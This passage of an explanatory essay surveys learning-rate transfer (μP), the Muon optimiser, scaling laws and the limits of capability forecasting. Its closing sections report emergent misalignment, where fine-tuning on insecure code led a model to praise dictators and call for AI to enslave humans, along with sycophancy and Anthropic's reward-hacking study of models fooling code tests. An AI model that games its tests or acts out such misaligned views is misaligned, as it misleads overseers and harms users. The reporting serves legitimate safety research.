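The result closest to a design rule is maximal update parametrisation, or μP. Developers usually tune hyperparameters on a small model, but its best learning rate is often wrong for the large one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained simple image classifiers whose hidden layers ranged in width from 256 to 8,192 units. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten over that range. At the rate that suited the narrowest network, the widest trained very badly or not at all.

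The cause is a difference in how random numbers and training updates add up. A unit in a hidden layer multiplies each of its n inputs by a parameter and sums the results:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose a unit in a network multiplies each of its n inputs by a parameter and adds the results, and each input has a size of about 1. Developers start the parameters at random positive or negative values with a size of about 1/√n. The positive and negative terms largely cancel, so the sum has a size of about √n × 1/√n = 1 at any width.

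Training updates cancel much less. As Microsoft's *µTransfer*, a plain-language account of the research, explains, updates come from data and therefore contain correlations that random starting values lack. Adam moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate η. If all the moves push z in the same direction, then

change in z ≈ nη

With a learning rate of 0.008 at width 256, one step can change z by about 2. At width 8,192 the same rate can change it by about 66, enough to wreck training. μP therefore makes the hidden-layer rate inversely proportional to width:

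0.008 × 256 / 8,192 = 0.00025

Since 8,192 × 0.00025 is again about 2, a step has the same effect in both networks. (The 2 is an upper limit, because real updates never line up perfectly with every input.)

Lowering every learning rate in the model to 0.00025 would make the word embeddings learn 32 times more slowly for no benefit. These embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent each word at the start of the network, and they do not involve a sum over n terms. Under μP they keep the rate of 0.008, while the output layer gets smaller starting values and a lower rate. Developers can then tune a narrow model and copy its settings to a wide one, because μP adjusts them for width.

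Yang and colleagues tested this in 2022 by tuning a 40-million-parameter model and using the same settings to train a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which was large for the time. Tuning took 7% as much computing as pretraining. The resulting model had a loss of 1.98 on text it had not seen, compared with 2.03 for a new run with GPT-3's original settings. Overall, it performed about as well as the original 13-billion-parameter GPT-3.

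The team reported two flaws in the comparison. It had mistakenly given the new run a different form of attention, and it had trained the μP model with higher numerical precision because training kept diverging. Some of the improvement may have come from these differences. μP also did better in a test on BERT-large, an older language model with 350 million parameters. Settings from a 13-million-parameter model gave a loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for settings that other developers had already tuned carefully. When the team copied the small model's settings without μP, training diverged.

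μP does not supply the 0.008. Developers still have to find that number by a sweep, but they can run the sweep on a cheap model. Durand and Lesley's propeller tests worked in much the same way, but aircraft designers had a sound reason to trust the ratio they used for scaling. The reason μP works is less clear, and even its inventors found part of it puzzling. Tuning on a small model is only worthwhile if the best settings stop changing with width while the model's performance continues to improve. Yang and colleagues found that this happens but could not explain it. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) establishes the transfer mathematically for linear networks, which are far simpler than any language model.

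### Who uses μP, and where it fails

*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that many developers of open models have used versions of μP. The evidence for closed models is indirect. Meta used an internal method called MetaP for Llama 4, configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest μP, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cites an early paper on it.

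The Korean company Kakao used μP on a much larger model than the 2022 tests did. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kakao's researchers trained a 155-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which each word activates only some of the parameters. The best learning rate stayed the same when they made a small test model two, four and eight times as wide. μP has no rule for the length of training, so they measured how the best rate changed with training length in short runs and extended the trend to 10 trillion tokens. They kept the number of layers fixed because μP is unreliable when depth changes. The final run used about 98 times as much computing as the small runs used for the extrapolation.

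The large model trained stably, so the predicted rate was at least workable. To find out whether it was the best, Kakao would have had to train the model again at other rates, which is the expense it was trying to avoid.

*Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), which compares μP with a rival method on image models, also reports a problem with depth. μP did about as well as the rival on models about as deep as the small model used for tuning, but it did not transfer well to a much deeper one. This limit is expected, because the theory covers only width.

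A more worrying result comes from Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*. They compared μP with a formula fitted to the results of small runs:

learning rate ∝ N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the data lowers the recommended rate by about 22%. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, and at both sizes the fitted formula gave better results. After a final stage of training on higher-quality data, the smaller model scored 43.5% with the formula and 42.2% with μP on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The gap is modest, but μP lost even on the 4-billion-parameter model, which differed in size from the small model only in width.

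Zhou and colleagues also found that the numbers inside their models did not grow out of control as width increased, even without μP. They did when the researchers left out a newer component that keeps attention scores from growing too large. Developers had partly solved the problem by changing the architecture, which made μP, the remedy from theory, less necessary.

Kosson and colleagues question the explanation itself. μP assumes that updates line up with a layer's inputs equally well at every width. In language models this was true only briefly at the start of training. Later, updates in wider networks lined up less well, so μP's lower learning rate should have made the wide networks learn too slowly. They did not, because of weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Over a long run, the shrinking and the updates balance, and each step then changes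 the parameters by a fraction proportional to

√(ηλ)

where λ is the strength of the weight decay. In the earlier example, μP divides η by 32. If λ stays the same, the fractional change falls by a factor of √32, or 5.7. But in the version of weight decay that works best with μP, λ rises by a factor of 32, so the product is unchanged and μP's reduction eventually has no effect. Kosson and colleagues could get much of μP's remaining benefit by raising the learning rate more gradually at the start of training.

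Conversely, μP can work where the theory gives no reason to expect it. Some recent language models combine attention with state-space layers, which process long texts with less computation. μP's mathematics does not cover those layers, so theorists derived a separate rule for them. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, tested both rules on seven architectures. Under ordinary μP, the best learning rate was the same at every width. Under the separate rule, it changed with width in all six architectures that contained state-space layers. Most of the runs were short, and the learning rates tested were spaced about a factor of three apart, so a small change under μP could have gone unnoticed.

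These studies support μP as a useful rule of thumb for width, but they give less support to the theory behind it. Engineers need to know why a rule works mainly so they can predict when it will stop working, and researchers are still finding out by experiment when μP stops working.

### Muon, an optimiser partly derived from theory

Theory has also influenced the learning rules themselves. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024, and developers have since used it in very large models such as Kimi K2. Adam treats each parameter separately, but the parameters of a layer form a table, or matrix, that acts on its inputs as a whole. An update to this matrix usually has a few strong directions and many weak ones. Muon makes them all about equally strong. If the update is

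G = USVᵀ

where U and Vᵀ describe the directions and S lists their strengths, Muon uses approximately UVᵀ. Strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 all become about 1.

This has a theoretical justification. If a developer limits how much an update can change a layer's output for any input of a given size, UVᵀ is the update within that limit that reduces the loss fastest, at least for small steps. The argument does not show that this is the right limit to impose, or that the fastest small step leads to the best model after trillions of tokens.

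Muon still needed repairs before developers could use it at scale. *MuonAll* (2025) describes how researchers added weight decay and adjusted the size of the updates before training a 16-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens. In fine-tuning an existing model, Muon did no better than AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay. Moonshot later made another repair by limiting attention scores in Kimi K2.

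*Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) reports that Muon usually makes rapid progress early in training and then slows down, and that developers have no clear guidance on when it will beat AdamW. Developers therefore decide by trial whether to use it. The team behind the Portuguese language models in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) ran a trial on about 25 billion tokens, saw that training was steadier with Muon, and adopted it for the full run. Simon and colleagues count Muon among theory's practical successes, but also list what makes a good optimiser as an open question.

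### Is a useful theory possible?

Researchers have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades, and a sceptic may reasonably conclude that none exists. Simon and colleagues reply that networks worth studying are fairly recent, that many more people now work on the problem, and that other sciences took decades to develop. They expect progress on ten open questions, including whether theory can eliminate every hyperparameter, within the next decade, which would be quick for a science but slow by the AI industry's standards.

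Another objection is that the networks theorists understand are too simple to teach us much about a frontier model. Simon and colleagues agree that a full account of language models is far off. In the near term, they hope for "local theories", which explain one piece of the process well enough to be useful. μP is one of their main examples.

Some AI safety researchers who like the paper are not persuaded by this reply. They point out that theorists have mostly explained what experimenters already knew, and that engineers who train large language models report little use for the results. They also think developers could have found rules like μP by experiment or from a very simple model, and Zhou and colleagues' fitted formula gives that view some support. But someone has to know which quantities to fit, and before μP many researchers assumed that good settings for small models would work unchanged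 on large ones.

Researchers also disagree about how much a theory should focus on data rather than training. Large networks trained on images with real labels do well on new images. The same kind of network can also memorise images with random labels, but what it learns from them is useless for any new image. An explanation of the networks' success must therefore involve the data. Some sceptics conclude that researchers need a theory of data more than a theory of training. Simon and colleagues want both, and they admit that nobody yet has a good mathematical description of natural data such as language. This seems to be the largest gap in their programme, because nearly everything a language model learns comes from text.

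AI might work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues doubt it will do so alone and expect the important advances to come from people working with AI. They add that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can read, which ARC's approach probably would not provide.

### Explaining a network after training

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network by examining its internals, usually after training. Its researchers look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, and for circuits, which combine features into a computation. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology. Each deals with things that are hard to express at the level below. For example, nobody can write a formula that tells dogs from cats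 using the brightness of each pixel, but an interpretability researcher might find a feature that responds to dogs.

Interpretability researchers commonly assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, and that only a few features are active at once. A theory of training might show when these assumptions hold. Interpretability research also gives theorists specific results to explain. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small network that had learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. They found that it used sines and cosines, and theorists have since worked out, in simplified settings, why training leads to that solution.

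Large language models have been much harder to reverse-engineer. Interpretability researchers have split into an ambitious camp, which still wants a full scientific explanation, and a pragmatic camp, which wants tools for particular problems. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Nanda, announced in late 2025 that it was moving to the pragmatic camp. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features that people can often name. A much simpler detector, trained directly on the same activity, worked better. The team now prefers to start with a concrete safety problem, try simple methods first and measure whether they help.

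This is a sensible response to the evidence, and a tool can be valuable without a full explanation. But the response brings interpretability closer to the rest of AI development, where researchers keep whatever scores well. It also makes this team less likely to provide the general understanding that critics of trial and release want.

### What a safety-minded designer would gain

If learning mechanics succeeds, developers could set learning rates and batch sizes with few or no trial runs. They would waste less computing power and know better which small experiments to trust. Interpretability researchers could learn when their tools are reliable. Regulators might also benefit, since Simon and colleagues argue that a technology nobody can describe clearly is hard to regulate.

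A designer who wants safe behaviour would need more than this. μP, for example, is useful only when a small model and a large one share their best settings but have learned different things. A developer can copy a learning rate from the small model to the large one without any assurance that the two will respond alike to a request for help with a weapon.

Learning mechanics also gives up worst-case guarantees to pursue accurate predictions of average behaviour. Averages are enough to predict how much a wooden floor will sag but not to rule out its collapse, and AI safety often depends on ruling out the worst case. Suppose one reply in a million is dangerous, and each such reply adds 10 to the loss. The average loss rises by 0.00001, about one four-thousandth of the improvement that made SwiGLU attractive to developers. A theory could therefore predict the average loss almost perfectly without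 predicting the dangerous replies.

Such a designer would probably benefit most from the programme's tools for choosing data. A theory that connected a model's training examples and rewards to its behaviour would be much closer to the joist formula, provided it covered rare behaviour as well as averages. Simon and colleagues have their strongest results so far on the size of training steps, and have shown much less about what a model learns from a particular set of examples.

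## Can a model's performance be calculated before it is trained?

Before a large training run, developers can forecast the loss at the end of pretraining quite accurately. They use a scaling law, a formula fitted to the losses of smaller models. Researchers found through experiments, rather than from a theory of learning, that loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow, and they extended the curve to models they had not yet built.

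### A formula for the loss

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At DeepMind, they trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that a perfect model would still have, since nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The second term is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is that due to limited training data. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters cuts the second term by 21%, and doubling the data cuts the third by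 18%.

The team used its results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For this model the formula gives

406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34 = 0.083

410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28 = 0.163

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

A loss of 1.94 corresponds to giving the right next token a probability of about 14%, as a geometric average.

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, checked the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the runs from the colours of the dots in a published graph. The published constants fitted these points badly. One cause was that the exponent β, 0.2849, had been rounded to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical run. The other was a mistake in the fitting program that made it stop before it had found the best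 values. The same mistake produced error ranges so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

Besiroglu and colleagues' own fit was

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

which gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97. The two versions differ by less than 2% here, but they disagree more about how far loss can ever fall. The old floor was 1.69 and the new one is 1.82.

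### Splitting a computing budget

The formula is useful for design because a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so doubling the model's size means halving the data. The table uses the refitted formula to compare three ways of using Chinchilla's budget of about 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
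|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 9.8 trillion | 0.160 | 0.037 | 2.01 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| 280 billion | 350 billion | 0.050 | 0.125 | 1.99 |

The refitted formula gives a best size of about 73 billion parameters, with 18 tokens per parameter, close to the rule of thumb of 20 that many developers took from the Chinchilla work. The original constants give about 41 billion parameters, but by the refitted formula that model's loss would be only about 0.003 higher. A developer can therefore get the constants somewhat wrong and still get nearly the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues had also estimated the best split in two other ways, both of which gave a model larger than 41 billion parameters, and they chose a size near the top of the range of their estimates.

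They then compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model trained with about the same computing power but with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, as the formula had recommended, and scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. It did better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four. Some of the gain may have come from the team's switch to a better optimiser.

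Developers had built models as large as Gopher partly because of an earlier scaling law. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised anyone with ten times the computing power to make the model 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues advised multiplying both by about 3.2. With a thousand times the computing power, the first rule gives a model 166 times as large, and the second gives one 32 times as large.

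The 2020 law was wrong because of how the researchers collected their measurements. They used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, regardless of length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. Many of their models were also very small. The points still fell on a smooth curve, and nothing in the curve showed that the recommendations based on it were poor.

A developer may also want something other than the lowest loss for a given amount of training computation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-to-1 rule applies only to that goal, and that many developers now train small models on far more data because small models are cheaper to run. SmolLM3, for example, had about 3,700 tokens per parameter. The formula can be used for this goal too. By the refitted version, a model half Chinchilla's size would reach the same loss with about 3.6 trillion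 tokens. Training it would take 30% more computing power than training Chinchilla, but each use would take roughly half as much. A developer can work out this trade-off on paper, as an engineer does when choosing between deeper joists and closer spacing.

### How far ahead the curve holds

The most famous forecast of this kind concerned GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a simpler formula,

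L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the computing power used in training and a, b and c are constants. The smaller models in the fit used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after the main run began, without looking at partial results, and tested it on code from its own systems that was not in the training data. The final loss landed on the curve, although the report gives a graph and not a figure for the error.

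OpenAI wanted such forecasts because tuning a run of that size by repeated trials was impractical. Developers can also check the run against the forecast, since a loss well above the curve suggests a fault. But the forecast holds only if the large model is trained as well as the small ones were, and OpenAI had worked extensively on methods that behaved the same way at every scale. Rules such as μP, which adjusts the learning rate for a wider network, serve this purpose.

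Others have had less success, even when predicting across a much smaller gap in computing power. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) describes a test of the Chinchilla formula on Hoffmann and colleagues' own runs. The formula matched the data well when it was fitted to all the runs. Its accuracy fell when the researchers fitted it only to the smaller runs and predicted the larger ones, which used up to 50 times as much computing power, and it fell further as the gap widened. OpenAI's task was easier in one respect, because it was predicting a single model built by a consistent recipe, whereas this test covered many combinations of model size and amount of data.

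Hoffmann and colleagues noted that at their largest budgets, the best model size had begun to grow more slowly than their formula implied. They also noted that they never trained on the same text twice, so their results do not cover developers who have run out of new text.

A loss figure also depends on how the developer divides text into tokens. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 0.1. If the word is one token, the loss on it is 2.3. If the developer's software splits the word into two tokens, the total loss is still 2.3, but the average per token is about 1.15. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes Anthropic's models look better on loss per token. A forecast of loss is therefore mainly useful within the company that makes it.

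### From loss to abilities

People buy a model for what it can do, not for its loss. OpenAI also tried to forecast how well GPT-4 would write short Python programs, using a set of problems called HumanEval. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Then it fitted a curve to the logarithm of the pass rate, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The forecasts were very accurate for one group and nearly as good for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

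The method works only for problems that every model in the fit can solve at least once in many attempts. It can forecast how much better a model will get at something small models occasionally manage, but not whether a model will gain an ability they never show. OpenAI also found that larger models did steadily worse on a task called Hindsight Neglect until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

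Researchers have argued since 2022 about abilities that seem to appear suddenly. Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if small models score no better than chance and larger ones do well, so that researchers can't predict the improvement from the small models' results. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers measure performance. Suppose a task has ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right half the time will finish about one task in 1,000. At 80% per step it finishes 11% of tasks, and at 95% it finishes 60%. Even if models improve gradually on each step, someone who records only finished tasks will see almost no progress and then a sharp rise.

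This explains some of the jumps but not all. Later researchers found tasks on which the jump remained after they changed the scoring, and others found that some abilities become predictable only once a model's loss has dropped below a certain level. Users care about whether the model finishes the task, so a smoother score helps a forecaster only if the steps improve predictably and the forecaster knows which steps the task requires.

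*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies a reason why even multiple-choice test scores are hard to forecast. The researchers gave twelve standard tests to models from five families, all with 13 billion parameters or fewer. For each question, they measured how closely a model's score followed the computing power used to train it.

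The researchers first measured the probability that a model gave to the correct answer out of everything it could have written. On about 90% of questions in one science test, this probability closely followed computing power (a correlation above 0.75). When they compared the correct answer only with the wrong answers on offer, as a multiple-choice test does, the share of questions with such a close correlation fell to 40%. It fell again when they counted only whether the model chose correctly. The other tests showed the same pattern.

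For example, suppose one model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong answer 0.01. A larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The correct answer has become twice as likely, as a scaling law might predict, but the larger model gets the question wrong. To forecast the result, a developer would also have to predict the probability of each wrong answer. Schaeffer and colleagues think this may be possible, so the problem may lie partly in what people have tried to predict so far.

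*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, many of them well-known benchmarks, to see how often performance follows a simple curve as loss falls. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of the tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores jumped suddenly, got worse, changed direction, scattered widely or showed no trend.

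The choice of text for measuring loss also affected which training data seemed better. On a question-answering task, one set of training data seemed to give better results when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, and the other did when they measured it on computer code. They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On one, a test of common sense, the first group's scores rose and fell while the second group's followed a smooth curve, probably because of differences such as the number of answer choices each group offered.

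The 39% figure comes from one study's models and tasks, so it is not a general success rate. Lourie and colleagues say that better measurement might make forecasts more reliable. The earlier study had also claimed that an average over many tasks is easier to predict than any one of them. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a still more encouraging result. If two models are trained on the same pretraining data and reach the same loss, they have roughly equal ability, even if they differ in size, architecture and hyperparameters. A developer who keeps the data fixed can therefore learn a good deal about a model's ability from its loss, but data is one of the things developers most often change to improve a model.

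### What reinforcement learning adds

All these forecasts concern pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that companies use them to agree on limits. In a December reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. His main objection was that loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning.

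His examples illustrate the point well. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them in a table. The index in the last column combines many benchmarks into one score.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI measured these losses on its own code, so they are not comparable with Chinchilla's. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher, so loss still matters. But o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

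The Chinchilla formula has no term for reinforcement learning, and adding one would be difficult. Pretraining always has the same task, so one number can describe it. Reinforcement learning uses thousands of different tasks and scoring programs, which developers keep changing. Progress on one kind of task may not carry over to another.

Outside forecasters have mostly extended trends over time instead. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results and tested how well each predicted results it had not been fitted to. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence that progress had accelerated, driven by models trained to reason before answering. On Epoch AI's capability index, which uses the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first of these models appeared in September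 2024. Models without such reasoning had gained 6 points a year. A forecaster who extended that older trend for two years would have predicted a gain of 12 points instead of 28.

The usual measure for agents is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI estimates that its growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. The measure is also running out of hard enough tasks. *My picture of the present in AI* describes the older version as mostly saturated, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A forecast of an agent's time horizon is hard to check once testers have no tasks long enough for the agent to fail.

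### Forecasts based on computing power alone

Many public forecasts start from how much computing power companies will have. Kaplan's post weakens this approach, because he writes that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to the recent growth in abilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders had generally guessed too high. The count includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. A commenter there adds that the largest models could have used more, because the claim covers only "most" models.

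A scaling law holds for one way of training models. When developers find a better way, the constants change, and the same computing power produces a lower loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate held for two years, a run of 10²⁵ operations would do what had previously taken 3.6 × 10²⁶. A forecaster who counted only operations would have missed this 36-fold gain. One who also relied on inflated public guesses about Claude's training compute would have attributed to computing power improvements that came from better methods.

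Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, partly because researchers need it to find better methods. Small experiments do not always reveal these methods. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little or even some harm in small models and become valuable only in large ones. A developer who tests an idea only in a small model may therefore discard one that would have helped a large model.

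OpenAI's own figures show that its pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, according to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Since February 2026 it has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. This does not refute scaling laws, since OpenAI could have used more computing power, better methods or both, and its staff may well have predicted each model's loss. But outsiders who knew only the earlier trend could not have predicted such an abrupt change.

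Regulators have a similar problem. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ training operations had left the July break-in at Hugging Face outside the rules (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵, and McCandlish wants the rules to also depend on what a model can do. If methods keep improving at close to the recent rate, a lower threshold will also go out of date.

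### Does a fitted curve count as a design theory?

Scaling laws, like Durand and Lesley's propeller measurements, are useful for design even without an explanation of why they work. By that standard, they are a design theory for pretraining loss. A developer can start from a target loss and a budget, work out a suitable model size and amount of data, and expect to come close to the target, as long as the data and training method stay much the same as in the smaller runs.

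The margin is less secure than it is for timber, since the error ranges on the most influential scaling law were about 50 times too narrow for two years. Scaling laws also lack the known limit that the joist formula has. Developers have extended one curve by a factor of 10,000 and had trouble extending another by a factor of 50, and they have no general rule for telling in advance whether an extension will work. An explanation would be most useful for supplying such a rule. Lourie and colleagues want a theory of why scaling is sometimes predictable, and they think its main test should be whether it identifies the cases where scaling is unpredictable.

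The case that abilities can be calculated before training is much weaker. With the data held fixed, loss is a fair guide to what a pretrained model can do on average, and a developer can forecast performance on some individual tasks after checking that it follows a curve. Neither method predicts the model's abilities after reinforcement learning. Even the people with the best private data face this limit. In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

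## Can developers foresee how a training change alters behaviour?

Developers usually change a model's training to get one particular effect, such as a friendlier tone or fewer dangerous answers. They can often predict that effect, since a model rewarded for friendliness will probably sound friendlier. It is much harder to predict what else will change, and in which situations. In April 2026 OpenAI published an unusually complete account of a training change that caused problems it had not foreseen.

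### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how a reward for a playful style also taught the company's models to mention goblins. ChatGPT used to let users choose a personality, and one option was called "Nerdy". The instructions for Nerdy asked for an enthusiastic mentor who used playful language and did not take themselves too seriously, and a reward signal encouraged this style during reinforcement learning.

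The first clear signs came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few replies asked colleagues to include both words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which OpenAI did not find especially alarming.

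A few months later, with GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed many more mentions of creatures. OpenAI found that Nerdy replies made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". By those figures, the word was about 78 times as common in Nerdy replies as in the rest. Staff then used Codex to compare the model's training replies to the same problems with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the replies with creature words higher.

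A small preference can have a large effect because reinforcement learning applies it over and over. As a rough model, suppose each round of training multiplies the odds that a reply mentions a goblin by 1 + s. Then

odds after n rounds = starting odds × (1 + s)ⁿ

If one reply in 1,000 initially mentions a goblin and s is 0.02, the share reaches only 1.9% after 150 rounds but 28% after 300. Developers can easily dismiss a tic that grows this way until it is widespread. These values are illustrative, and s would not stay constant in a real run.

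The reward explains the mentions of goblins in Nerdy replies, but a third of the mentions were in other replies, where OpenAI had not applied it. When staff tracked the words during training, they found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. One set of parameters produces every personality, so an update that strengthens a habit in one setting can strengthen it in others.

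OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Developers reuse some of a model's outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample replies. If those outputs mention goblins, the next round of training makes the model even more likely to mention them. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found mentions of frogs, though most of these were legitimate.

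In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. This came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to reduce these mentions.

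The explanation is convincing, though OpenAI does not report retraining the same model without the Nerdy reward, which would settle the question. Staff could only find the explanation afterwards, because the comparison of scores relied on their already knowing which words to look for. A reward for playful language presumably favours hundreds of words, and nothing in OpenAI's account would let a developer predict which one would spread.

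The goblins did little harm, unlike the flattery that an update to GPT-4o had produced a year earlier. Researchers have since deliberately produced much worse cases to find out when a narrow change in training affects behaviour more broadly.

### When a narrow flaw spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For example, it praised dictators or wrote that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

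Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, and one of their control experiments suggests a cause. They kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a security class. A model trained on these examples stayed almost entirely well behaved outside programming, so the code alone could not have caused the misalignment. A model can fit the original examples by learning to write insecure code or by learning to act like someone who harms users, and the second would affect far more than its code.

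Later in 2025, a team at OpenAI led by Miles Wang found more direct evidence for this. They identified a pattern of internal activity linked to morally dubious characters and showed that it controlled much of the effect. They also restored a misaligned model by training it on a few hundred examples of good behaviour, so this kind of damage seems easy to repair if someone notices it.

Training on data other than code can have the same effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and the model's score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

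In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task to see whether better hyperparameters could avoid misalignment outside the task. They found no strong example of a run that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. The damage was also uneven, with far worse answers to some questions than to others.

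All of these experiments used deliberately flawed data. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, a flaw that arises by itself, in which a model uses tricks to earn a high score. They further trained a pretrained model on documents describing tricks that would fool tests of its code. Then they applied reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training, which they chose because the tricks worked there.

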